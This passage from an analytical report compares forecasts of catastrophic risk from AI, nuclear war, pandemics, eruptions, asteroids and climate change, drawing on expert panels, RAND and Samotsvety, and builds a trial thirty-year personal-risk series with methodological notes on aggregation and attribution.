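Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried than the others, so the results give no reason to choose 2% over 12% as the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

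Forecasters with high reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's answers, tended to give lower estimates. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this score, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, although that top fifth was only five people. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters earned their higher scores mainly by predicting one another. They are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together, so a high score may only show that someone knows the group.

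Superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress, which can explain part of the gap between their risk estimates and those of AI experts, but not most of it. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters answered a survey that asked about the risk if AGI arrived by 2070. On that assumption, their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 1%, compared with the 0.225% that the same people had given in the tournament. The median for the AI experts who answered rose from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who has since become certain that AGI will arrive by 2070 should therefore raise the estimate about fourfold, to half of what the experts gave without that assumption.

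Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, and they did so slightly.

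### Slow and rapid progress in the 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel monthly, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel also supplied the 2026 AGI forecasts used earlier, and the question it answers here includes the speed of progress. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

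Respondents estimated, for two scenarios, the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' forecasts without assuming either scenario.

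To turn these cumulative figures into annual risks, let P₁ be the probability at the start of a period of n years and P₂ the probability at its end. The annual risk within the period is:

p = 1 − ((1 − P₂) / (1 − P₁))^(1/n)

For rapid progress between 2031 and 2050, this is 1 − (0.95/0.99)^(1/20), or 0.21%. Each date in the table means the end of that year, and time is counted from the start of June 2026.

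| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Annual risk to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.017% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 0.066% | 0.086% | 0.062% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

In all three curves, the annual risk is lower after 2050 than in the twenty years before. A constant annual risk calculated from the 2100 figure would therefore understate the risk during most of the working life of someone who is young today.

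The institute describes the effect of rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because a world in which AI advances that quickly might also have an arms race between major powers, which would be dangerous in other ways.

Even these periods may be too long to show how the risk changes over time. In September 2026, the institute's automated system, which collects forecasts from four AI models, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% within twelve months and 0.47% by the end of 2030. The 2030 forecast averages 0.11% a year, but if the twelve-month forecast is right, the average for the remaining years is about 0.14%, fourteen times the risk in the first year. The risk probably also rises over the period of the human panel's forecast, which averages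 0.066% a year up to 2030.

A person's risk of death is again between a tenth of each figure and the full figure. Over the thirty years from June 2026, someone in the same position as the man in the 2022 chart would have a risk of dying in an AI catastrophe of at most 1.1% if progress is slow, 2.3% with no assumption about progress, and 5.6% if progress is rapid. The chart's 3.7% is above the panel's main forecast but within the range for rapid progress.

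A chart should use the row that assumes no particular scenario, which depends on how likely the experts thought each scenario was. The figures in *Introducing LEAP*, 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, cannot serve as weights because they are forecasts of how panellists would vote in 2030, as the institute's later correction made clear. The panel's spring 2026 forecasts, with a median date of 2050 for AGI, suggest that most experts expected slower progress than in the rapid scenario.

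Panels have repeatedly underestimated the speed of AI progress, so a reader may want to give more weight to the rapid row. Someone certain of rapid progress would raise the forecast from 2% to 5% for 2050 and from 5% to 10% for 2100. Both changes are smaller than the disagreement between superforecasters and experts in 2022.

### AI's share of the total

With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one from AI. It is tempting to subtract and conclude that everything else together carries a 5% risk. The subtraction would be correct for a single person, but the median for AI and the median for all causes can come from different people. Suppose a panel had three members:

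| Forecaster | AI | Any cause | Everything except AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 15% | 14% | 7% |
| B | 10% | 11% | 1% | 91% |
| C | 20% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Median | 10% | 15% | 14% | 50% |

The medians for AI and for any cause are the same as in the real panel. Subtracting the AI median from the any-cause median gives 5%, but the median forecast for everything except AI is 14%. Dividing the AI median by the any-cause median gives 67%, but the median forecaster's AI share of the total risk is 50%.

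The solution is to do the arithmetic for each person first and then take the median. The institute did this for AI's share of the total risk, and got 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. The first figure happens to equal 10% divided by 15%, but it didn't have to. The institute could calculate the risk from everything except AI in the same way and add it to the chart, which doesn't currently show it.

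In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' medians for extinction from each separate cause add up to 0.47%, less than half of their 1% for extinction from any cause. Many of them probably just wrote 1% for the total, so treating the difference as the risk from causes nobody had named could be a large error.

Respondents also disagreed about which risks to attribute to AI. Those who attributed a large share to it argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others considered the main non-AI dangers substantial in their own right. The two groups may therefore attribute an AI-assisted pandemic to different causes, even if they agree on its probability.

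### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

The ninth wave also included a question about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% from the public. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance of it coming by 2035 and 25% by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives about a 31% chance of such an event by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

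Respondents most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

The event in this forecast adds almost nothing to each person's risk of death. A 62% chance by 2050 is about 3.9% a year. If each event killed exactly 50 people, the average would be about two deaths a year worldwide, or an annual risk of 1 in 4 billion per person. The event could also meet the financial threshold without killing anyone.

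Its advantage is that forecasters may find out within a few years whether they were right, but the answer could depend on who decides what counts as driven by AI. A strike like the one on the Iranian primary school would pass the threshold for deaths, but it would count only if the judges blamed the targeting system.

### From 2022 to 2026

The tournament and the panel used almost the same definition of an AI catastrophe and the same three end dates, so a reader could easily join their results into a trend line.

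| | AI experts, October 2022 | Panel experts, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 5% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12% | 5% |
| Annual risk to 2030 | 0.043% | 0.066% |
| Annual risk, 2031–2050 | 0.24% | 0.086% |
| Annual risk, 2051–2100 | 0.15% | 0.062% |

Experts' cumulative estimates of the risk from AI fell for every target date over the four years, even though AI advanced faster than most of them had expected. But their estimate of the annual risk up to 2030 rose by half, because a similar probability now covers 4.6 years instead of 8.2, while their estimate of the annual risk after 2030 fell by more than half.

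The panel and the method both changed between 2022 and 2026, so neither change in the forecasts shows that anyone revised an opinion. The 2022 figures come from about 30 AI experts, whom the institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. The 2026 panel draws on a wider range of professions. The experts' forecast for a catastrophe from any cause also halved, from 20% to 10%, as would be expected from a less worried group, since people who worry about one risk tend to worry about others. The 2022 forecasts followed four months of argument with reciprocal scoring, while the 2026 forecasts came from a survey open for three weeks.

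Putting the 2026 questions to the people who took part in 2022 would be the most direct way to link the tournament and the panel. Comparing their new answers with their old ones would show how much opinions had changed, and comparing their new answers with the panel's would show how much depends on who answers. Without that, the tournament and the panel each provide a single data point, from 2022 and 2026 respectively. The panel can start a series once the institute asks the same members the same question again and reports how each member's answers changed. Karger's model for this is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected economists' forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s.

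## Two comparisons across causes from 2024

In 2024, two groups compared AI with a wider range of hazards than the expert panels had covered. RAND, an American policy research organisation, wrote an assessment for the US government that gives probabilities for only a few hazards. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, gave a probability for every hazard on its list, including an alien invasion.

### What the law asked for

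Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022. The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. Each report must include expert estimates of the cumulative risk of catastrophe and extinction over the next 30 years, and a forecast, in both numbers and words, of whether the risk will change much in the next ten years. Separate estimates for each threat are also required, but only "where reasonably feasible and credible".

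*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research on six hazards for the department. It gives no combined figure for the 30 years, although the Act's exception covers only the separate estimates. RAND's page for the report likewise offers estimates only "where feasible".

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
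| Asteroids and comets | Global devastation once in about 10 million years | Geological record and observations of the sky | Constant or falling |
| Supervolcanoes | One eruption in about 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, limited on global effects | Constant |
| Climate change | Over 90% for warming above 2°C this century, under 1% for above 4°C | Good for temperatures up to 2050, weak for knock-on effects | Rising |
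| Nuclear war | Other people's estimates for this century, from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Rising |
| Pandemics | No overall probability | Strong that natural ones will increase, little on accidents and engineered pathogens | Rising |
| AI | No probability | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Rising, or too uncertain to tell |

Willis and colleagues consider the evidence good enough to judge the likelihood of a catastrophe only for the risks in the first two rows. Over the Act's 30 years, their figures come to about 0.2% for a supervolcanic eruption and 0.0003% for an impact that devastates the whole world. The climate probabilities are for temperatures, not for a catastrophe. The last cell has two answers because Willis and colleagues mark the AI risk as increasing in a table in their assessment but call it too uncertain to determine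 in the text.

### Why RAND gives so few probabilities

The first of Willis and colleagues' two reasons is that the evidence is too sparse. AI is entirely new, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. Formal surveys of experts can sometimes fill such gaps, but Willis and colleagues doubt that they would work for very new or poorly understood risks.

The other reason is that the six hazards differ so much in their origins and evidence that ranking them by probability would be more misleading than informative. The assessment instead describes how each catastrophe could unfold, what it would damage and what people could do about it. This approach can show which steps in a chain of events researchers understand and where someone could interrupt it.

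Even a full set of probabilities from RAND would not give a person's risk of death, because the Act sets no minimum number of deaths for a global catastrophe. It defines one as something that would significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. Willis and colleagues also count damage to ecosystems, institutions and human capabilities, since a breakdown of government could be catastrophic while killing few people.

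Willis and colleagues give no probability for an AI takeover, but they still make a judgement about it. They call the likelihood over a century unknowable, but see "no compelling evidence" that a takeover could occur within 30 years. Most readers will conclude that the probability is low, but they can't tell whether that means 5% or 0.001%, and nobody will be able to score it as a forecast. They also made this judgement before two years in which AI advanced faster than most forecasters expected.

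### Samotsvety's numbers

In October 2024, seven Samotsvety forecasters estimated the chance that each of several causes would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. The table shows the main results.

| Cause | Chance within ten years | Published range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 18–40% | Combined answers |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10–30% | Combined answers |
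| Anything not on the list | 21% | 15–30% | Combined answers |
| Third world war | 12% | 5–40% | Combined answers |
| AI | 10% | 1–40% | Combined answers |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 1–5% | Combined answers |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2–2.5% | Combined answers |
| Volcanoes | 1% | 0.2–2% | Model |
| Solar storm | 0.2% | 0.00066–0.71% | Model |
| Asteroid impact | 0.02% | – | Model |

The forecasters used a model where they had a good one. For asteroids, they assumed that an object like the one that exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908 arrives every 300 years and has a 0.3% chance of hitting a sufficiently urban area, which gives 0.01% per decade. They assumed that an object 100 metres across arrives every 1,000 years, has a 66% chance of being deflected, and otherwise has a 3% chance of hitting such an area, which adds another 0.01%.

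A model can still involve a lot of judgement. For volcanoes, three methods gave 1.5–5%, 0.47–2.35% and 0.094–0.48% per decade, and the forecasters settled on 0.2–2%. Their 1% estimate is about fifteen times RAND's figure for supervolcanoes, mainly because they also considered smaller, more frequent eruptions that could kill a million people.

Where the question depended more on opinion and enough people had answered, the forecasters took the geometric mean of the odds. Each probability p first becomes odds, o = p / (1 − p). The combined odds of n forecasters are then:

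O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The combined probability is O / (1 + O). The six answers for AI were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, which combine to 9.7%. Their simple average is 17.3%. The geometric mean is lower because the two smallest answers pull it down strongly. The simple average is the right choice for someone who thinks each of the six forecasters is equally likely to be right, and using it would bring AI much closer to war and pandemics.

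The summary table gives 23% for war and 12% for a third world war, but the detailed sections give 25% and 15%. The answers listed in those sections produce the higher figures, apart from rounding. Adding one more answer to each list, equal to the lowest value in the summary table's range, produces the lower figures, so each section probably omits one forecaster's answer.

### From 33.5% to 22% for pandemics

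The pandemic forecast started with a count. The forecasters found four qualifying pandemics in the past 100 years: the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. Four in 100 years is 4% a year, so the chance of at least one in a decade is:

1 − (1 − 0.04)^10 = 33.5%

The 1918 influenza fell just outside the period. Extending the count back to 1918 would raise the result to about 38%.

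They checked the count by looking for years in which a pandemic killed more than 0.0118% of the world's population, equivalent to a million people in 2029. There were twelve such years, and counting each as a separate event would give a 72% chance per decade. But a pandemic can last several years, and deaths rose above the threshold only four times, which supports the original count.

The final 22% is the geometric mean of the odds given by six forecasters, not the result of a formula applied to the 33.5% base rate. Their forecasts were 30%, 28%, 25%, 24%, 21.6% and 10%, all below the base rate. They mentioned better treatments and lessons from COVID-19 as reasons for a lower figure, and bird flu, antibiotic resistance and the possibility that people would refuse to follow restrictions again as reasons for a higher one. Without the 10% forecast, the combined figure would be about 26%.

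In Madhav and colleagues' simulations, the chance that pandemics kill a million people in at least one year of a decade is 48%, more than twice Samotsvety's figure. The simulations cover only respiratory viruses, so including other diseases would make the difference larger.

### One event in several rows

Samotsvety counts an event under every cause that applies, so the sum of the percentages for all the causes, about 98%, is not the chance of a disaster. For example, if someone used a biological weapon invented by AI in a third world war, the deaths would count under AI, biological weapons, war and third world war.

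Leaving out the third world war, which the war category already includes, lowers the sum to 86%. If the remaining causes were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 61%. If they overlapped completely, it would be 23%, the same as for war alone. The published figures cannot narrow this down because they don't include the chance that two causes occur together.

Two forecasters' comments suggest that the overlap between AI and war is large. One gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, with a 70% chance of a million AI deaths if it arrived and a 20% chance otherwise. This works out to 40%, the top of the AI range, but it includes wars fought with AI. The other, commenting on war, also gave superintelligence a 40% chance, with a 60% chance of a deadly war if it arrived and 25% if not, which works out to 39%. The two highest answers may therefore be largely about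 the same wars. In another comment, a forecaster asked whether wars caused by AI belonged in the AI row, so part of the range from 1% to 40% may come from different readings of the question.

### From a million deaths to a personal risk

Samotsvety's threshold of a million deaths is 800 times lower than the 10% of humanity used in most of the surveys above. As with the MIT study's similar threshold, this leaves the personal risk very uncertain. The 10% chance for AI is about 1.05% a year, so the personal risk is between 0.00013% and 1.05% a year, depending on how many people die.

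The pandemic simulations average 2.5 million deaths a year and give a 6.3% annual chance of more than a million deaths, which implies about 40 million deaths in such a year. Combining that toll with Samotsvety's 22%, or 2.5% a year, gives a personal risk of death of about 0.012% a year, a little over a third of the 0.032% from the simulations alone. AI has no comparable set of death tolls, so its row cannot be converted in the same way.

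The table has no separate row for nuclear war. The forecasters list it among the questions they might have asked if they had had more energy, so an estimate for it would have to come from another source.

### Refusing a number or publishing a range

Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to basing policy on AI probabilities, would probably approve of RAND's caution. RAND also rates the evidence, whereas Samotsvety's ranges show only how closely the forecasters agree. For biological weapons, three forecasters answered 2%, 2% and 2.5%, a far narrower range than the 10–30% for natural pandemics. Yet Willis and colleagues find little evidence about deliberately engineered pandemics, while for natural ones there is a century of deaths to count.

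In rows for combined answers, the range runs from the lowest forecast to the highest, while in rows for models it can be a 90% interval. Drawing both as error bars on one chart would be misleading.

Even so, Samotsvety's approach is more useful for a comparative chart. Listing individual answers lets readers see the disagreement, average the answers differently and find mistakes, as with the war figures. The forecasts also have a clear threshold and deadline, so people can check them by late 2034. RAND gives no figure for AI, so a reader deciding how much to worry about it would still have to assume one. Many would assume zero, although the evidence supports zero no better than it supports 10%.

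Neither comparison is likely to provide a yearly series. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced the six-hazard assessment on 31 October 2024, and the Act does not require the next report until December 2033. RAND has since done a separate study of whether AI could cause extinction. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, RAND concluded that this is possible but extremely difficult, and that pandemics are a more plausible route than nuclear war or climate change.

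### Whether climate change can have a line

Willis and colleagues describe climate change as the cumulative effect of many harmful events across different places and times, so it doesn't fit well into a formula that multiplies the probability of one event by the share of people killed. One proposed threshold for a climate catastrophe is the death of 25% of humanity. They find no published study suggesting that a single event could kill that many people, and no evidence that a collapse of food supplies or the spread of disease would.

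The cited projections also appear to fall far short of the 10% threshold. One is 250,000 extra deaths a year by mid-century, and a later one is 529,000 a year by 2050, with an upper limit of 736,000. Even 736,000 deaths a year for a century would total 74 million, less than a tenth of the 800 million needed.

Even without a catastrophe, these projections can still provide a line for personal risk. Dividing the projected annual deaths by the 9.7 billion people expected in 2050 gives 0.0026% a year for the first estimate and 0.0055% for the second, between a twelfth and a sixth of the simulated risk from natural pandemics. Most of these deaths would be from ordinary causes such as heat, hunger and infectious disease. Mortality statistics already include such deaths, so the chart should show the climate line as part of ordinary mortality instead of adding it to the total.

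Extreme warming might add to this. Willis and colleagues put the chance of more than 4°C this century at about 1%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the share of humanity that much warming would kill. If it were certain to kill 10%, to take an illustrative figure, it would add 0.1% to the average person's probability of death by 2100. That is about 0.0013% a year, half the lower estimate for ordinary climate deaths. Simultaneous crop failure in several major farming regions is one of the steps that could lead to mass hunger, and published estimates of its annual probability range from 0.25% to 50% depending on the crop and region.

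Forecasters give higher figures than these projections suggest. The Metaculus forecasts from October 2025 imply a 3.5% chance that climate change or geoengineering will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Samotsvety gives a 2.5% chance that climate change will kill a million people in a single year by 2034, which is more deaths than the upper limit projected for 2050. One forecaster said this could happen through migration and conflict over water, and another said that deaths from climate change would be hard to separate from those due to unsustainable practices or bad luck. A line for climate catastrophes would therefore consist mostly of judgements about wars and famines that other lines may already include, while the line for ordinary climate deaths at least starts from projected deaths.

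## Assembling and updating one series

A trial series for one person shows how the lines fit together. The person lives in the UK and is 30 at the start of 2027. The series runs for thirty years, to the end of 2056, and gives a low, a middle and a high figure for each cause of death.

### The inputs

For AI, the low figure comes from the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament who were best at predicting other participants' answers. Hadshar gives their median chance of an AI catastrophe as 0.001% by 2030, 0.46% by 2050 and 1.82% by 2100, which comes to 0.63% for 2027–2056. The group expected a few of these catastrophes to end in extinction, so the average share killed must be at least about 12%. The middle figure is the 2026 expert panel's forecast with no assumption about the speed of progress. It comes to 2.3% over the thirty years, and the 50% share killed is an assumption. The high figure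 combines the panel's dates for AGI with Carlsmith's revised risk and assumes that a catastrophe would kill everyone.

The series reuses the three British estimates for nuclear war, which cover only a war between Russia and NATO. For natural pandemics, it uses the curve fitted to past epidemics, with deaths capped at either 10% or 100% of humanity, and then the simulations. The pandemic figures are world averages because neither source gives a British figure.

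The low, middle and high estimates for engineered pandemics come from different sources. The low estimate combines the biosecurity experts' 0.3% annual chance of an epidemic that kills over 100,000 people with an assumed death toll of 1.4 million. The middle estimate combines the superforecasters' 0.8% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 with an assumed death toll of 30% of people, the midpoint of the range that the 2022 chart's author suggested. The high estimate is the upper limit from the Metaculus forecasts of October 2025.

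The high figure for asteroids is the long-run base rate, and the low figure assumes surveys have already ruled out 90% of that risk. The middle figure assumes RAND's once-in-10-million-years impact kills everyone. The figures for eruptions combine the highest and lowest published frequencies with death tolls of 1%, 10% and 97% of the population.

The low figure for death from ordinary causes is 5.3%, taken from the 2022 chart, which covered ages 23 to 52. Adult death rates roughly double with every eight years of age, so a person seven years older would have about 1.8 times the risk over thirty years, which gives the high figure of 9.5%. The middle figure, 7%, is a round number between the two. Figures from a current UK life table should replace all three.

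The first three columns of figures show the annual chance of the event, multiplied where necessary by the share of people killed. The last column gives the low, middle and high personal risk over thirty years.

| Cause | Low, per year | Middle, per year | High, per year | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary causes | 0.18% | 0.24% | 0.33% | 5.3% / 7% / 9.5% |
| AI | 0.021% × 12% = 0.0025% | 0.079% × 50% = 0.039% | 0.26% × 100% = 0.26% | 0.07% / 1.2% / 7.4% |
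| Nuclear war | 0.01% × 10% = 0.001% | 0.05% × 50% = 0.025% | 1% × 90% = 0.9% | 0.03% / 0.7% / 24% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.032% | 0.3% / 0.6% / 1.0% |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.3% × 0.0175% = 0.00005% | 0.010% × 30% = 0.003% | 0.114% × 95% = 0.11% | 0.002% / 0.09% / 3.2% |
| Eruptions | 0.00009% × 1% = 0.0000009% | 0.0059% × 10% = 0.0006% | 0.0059% × 97% = 0.0057% | 0.00003% / 0.02% / 0.17% |
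| Asteroids | 0.0000037% | 0.00001% × 100% = 0.00001% | 0.000037% | 0.0001% / 0.0003% / 0.001% |

Adding up the middle figures gives a 9.6% risk of death. The method for competing risks lowers this to 9.4%.

### Which rankings hold

The ranking of two causes is secure if the low figure for one is above the high figure for the other. Nine of the 21 pairs meet this condition. Ordinary causes rank securely above natural and engineered pandemics, eruptions and asteroids. Natural pandemics rank securely above eruptions and asteroids. AI and nuclear war also rank securely above asteroids, as do engineered pandemics, though narrowly.

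The ranges do not show whether AI or nuclear war is the greater danger, or whether either is more dangerous than all ordinary causes combined. On the middle figures, AI is more dangerous than nuclear war, but the order would reverse if the annual chance of war were 0.08% instead of 0.05%, or if an AI catastrophe killed less than a third of people instead of half.

The ranking also depends on how much weight a reader gives the high figures. If the low, middle and high figures are equally likely to be right, their average is 8.2% for nuclear war and 2.9% for AI. Even for a reader who mostly trusts the middle figures, giving the high ones a weight of about 3% is enough to rank nuclear war first.

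The ranges themselves are probably too wide. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, point out that multiplying two ranges overstates the uncertainty, because two extreme values are less likely to occur together than either is alone. The high figure for nuclear war, for example, combines the highest chance of war with the highest share killed. If one input varies by a factor of R₁ and an independent one by a factor of R₂, and both ranges are 90% intervals on a logarithmic scale with a normal distribution, their product varies by a factor of:

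R = exp(√((ln R₁)² + (ln R₂)²))

For nuclear war, R₁ is 100 and R₂ is 9, so R is about 160 instead of 900. The thirty-year risk would then range from 0.07% to 11%. For eruptions, R falls from about 6,000 to 490, and the upper end of the risk range falls from 0.17% to 0.05%. AI and nuclear war would both rank securely above eruptions, but the order of AI, nuclear war and ordinary causes would still be uncertain. Most of the published inputs are the views of different people or groups rather than 90% intervals, so the narrower ranges are only a rough guide.

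### The risk in each year

The thirty-year totals don't show the large change in the balance between catastrophes and ordinary causes. The next table gives the middle personal risk for three single years. In it, the risk from ordinary causes doubles every eight years, and the risk from AI follows the panel's forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

| Cause | 2027 | 2041 | 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary causes | 0.05% | 0.18% | 0.65% |
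| AI | 0.033% | 0.043% | 0.031% |
| Nuclear war | 0.025% | 0.025% | 0.025% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.020% | 0.020% | 0.020% |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.003% | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Eruptions | 0.0006% | 0.0006% | 0.0006% |
| Asteroids | 0.00001% | 0.00001% | 0.00001% |

In 2027, a 30-year-old's combined risk of dying in one of these catastrophes is 0.08%, which is higher than their risk of dying from all ordinary causes. By 2056, the combined risk is about an eighth of the ordinary risk, almost entirely because the ordinary risk rises as the person ages. The AI figure for 2027 may be too high, since it is an average for the years up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's automated system estimated a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe within twelve months. If such a catastrophe killed half of humanity, using that estimate would lower the 2027 total to 0.05%, equal to the risk from ordinary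 causes.

The other lines are flat because the chosen inputs give only one rate for each risk. A flat line is a reasonable approximation for nuclear war. The superforecasters' medians in the 2022 tournament imply an annual chance of a nuclear catastrophe of 0.061% up to 2030, 0.067% from 2031 to 2050 and 0.045% after that. A flat line is harder to defend for engineered pandemics, since the technology is changing quickly.

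### What each entry has to record

To check or replace a figure, a reader needs to know exactly what it measures. Nine fields are enough for most entries, and the example shows them for the middle AI figure.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | AI, as the direct cause |
| Death threshold | More than 10% of humanity within five years |
| Estimate date | 19 May to 10 June 2026 |
| Period covered | Up to the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
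| Who estimated | Median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel |
| Question format | Cumulative percentage, no scenario assumed |
| Share killed | Not asked; 50% assumed |
| Range | None recorded; the slow and rapid forecasts are scenarios |
| Source version | Ninth wave, as published in 2026, with the date of copying |

The entry for the share killed should also state whether it includes later deaths from hunger and disease. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* calculates from Metaculus forecasts that about 45% of the extinction risk from nuclear war comes from cases where the population loss is below 95%, compared with 2% for AI. A share that counts only the initial deaths would therefore miss more of the nuclear risk than of the AI risk.

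The closest model for such a record is a public spreadsheet that the researcher Michael Aird launched in 2020 with the post *Database of existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020). It records who made each estimate, when, and what it was for, with notes on doubtful cases. People kept citing the 2008 Oxford survey, which had only 13 participants, and Aird worried readers would rely too heavily on whichever estimate they happened to have seen. He hoped seeing many estimates would make them rely less on any one.

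Aird (2020), a copy of the spreadsheet dated 20 May 2020, shows why the period covered needs its own field. Its extra columns convert estimates of total risk into annual ones. Three rows, including one for Bostrom's 25%, show an error because they have no number of years. The other eight average 0.22% a year, but that average combines estimates for extinction, existential catastrophe, the end of present civilisation and global catastrophe. Another column contains quality weights, with 10 for the 2008 survey and 1 for most other estimates. Using those weights would restore the reliance on one survey that Aird wanted to reduce.

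Recording the original units would also catch mistakes in converting fractions to percentages. Aird lists the researcher James Fodor's estimate of existential risk from AI as 0.05%, but Hadshar's comparison table has 0.0005%. As a fraction, 0.05% is 0.0005, so someone probably copied the fraction and added a percent sign, making the estimate 100 times too low. The 2020 spreadsheet seems to contain the same mistake for synthetic biology, with 0.0001% where Rowe and Beard's catalogue has 0.01%.

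### Deaths with two causes

The series needs a rule for deaths that belong to more than one line. One option is to assign each death to a single underlying cause, meaning the event that began the chain leading to it. Another is to count the death under every contributing cause. A third is to create a joint category, such as "AI and engineered pandemic".

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year by helping lone attackers make viruses that start epidemics. At the same average death toll per epidemic, expected deaths would be 2,100 a year without AI and 14,100 with it.

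Suppose a nuclear war starts because an AI warning system reports an attack that is not happening and leaders launch their missiles in response. Suppose also that such wars account for a fifth of the middle nuclear risk of 0.025% a year. The fifth is only an illustration, because none of the surveys asked for this share.

| Rule | AI-assisted pandemic, expected deaths a year | War that AI helped to start, personal risk a year |
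|---|---|---|
| One underlying cause | Engineered pandemics 14,100; AI 0 | Nuclear war 0.020%; AI 0.005% |
| Every contributing cause | Engineered pandemics 14,100; AI 12,000 | Nuclear war 0.025%; AI 0.005% |
| Joint category | Engineered pandemics 2,100; joint 12,000 | Nuclear war 0.020%; joint 0.005% |

Using one underlying cause keeps the total correct, but it can hide AI's contribution. In the first example, the attacker's decision began the chain, so none of the deaths count on the AI line, although 12,000 of them would not have happened without AI. If an AI system released a pathogen by itself, the deaths would belong on the AI line. People can also disagree about what began the chain. If the two countries were already fighting when the false alarm came, many people would say that the war did.

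Counting each death under every cause that contributed to it shows the full importance of AI, but the lines then add up to more than the total. In the pandemic example, they add up to 26,100 deaths when only 14,100 people would die. The US National Cancer Institute publishes charts of the chance of dying from various causes. It warns readers not to add the chances up and gives deaths from all causes a separate row.

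A joint category is the best way to store the data, because both of the other versions can be calculated from it. Adding the joint deaths to both lines gives the count by contributing cause, and assigning them to one line gives the count by underlying cause. However, forecasters have to answer more questions. Six catastrophe lines make 15 pairs, but only AI with nuclear war and AI with engineered pandemics are likely to matter much.

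The rule for classifying deaths can decide which catastrophe ranks first. In the trial series, the middle estimates of risk are 0.039% a year for AI and 0.025% for nuclear war. If a fifth of the AI risk came from nuclear wars started by AI, counting those deaths under nuclear war would put nuclear war ahead.

The 2022 tournament used fractions for a related problem. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that an outbreak would count as 0.3 of a laboratory leak if a panel thought there was a 30% chance that the pathogen had escaped from a laboratory. Fractions work when there is one true answer that nobody knows, but they do not settle how to divide a death between an attacker and an AI system if both were necessary.

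The cancer institute's treatment of smoking suggests a better way to show readers how much difference AI makes. Its charts show that a 60-year-old Black man in the US who has never smoked has a 13.6% chance of dying within ten years, compared with 36.5% for a smoker. Smoking changes the risk from many causes, so the institute compares people who smoke with people who never have. A risk series could show the pandemic and nuclear lines with and without advanced AI in the same way, if forecasters answered both versions of each question.

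### Counts and judgements on one chart

The trial series includes both frequencies from geological records and opinions about AI systems that nobody has built. Beard and colleagues' review suggests that an estimate's reliability depends on more than whether it is based on records. They examined 67 published estimates and rated ten methods for rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness. The table shows five of these methods, with examples from the series.

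| Method | Example | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from past events | Eruptions | Low | Low | High |
| Adapted scientific models | Pandemic simulations | High | High | Very low |
| One person's judgement | Carlsmith's risk from AI | Low to medium | Very low | High |
| Surveys of opinion | Middle figure for AI | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Structured discussion among experts | 2022 tournament | High to medium | Medium | Low |

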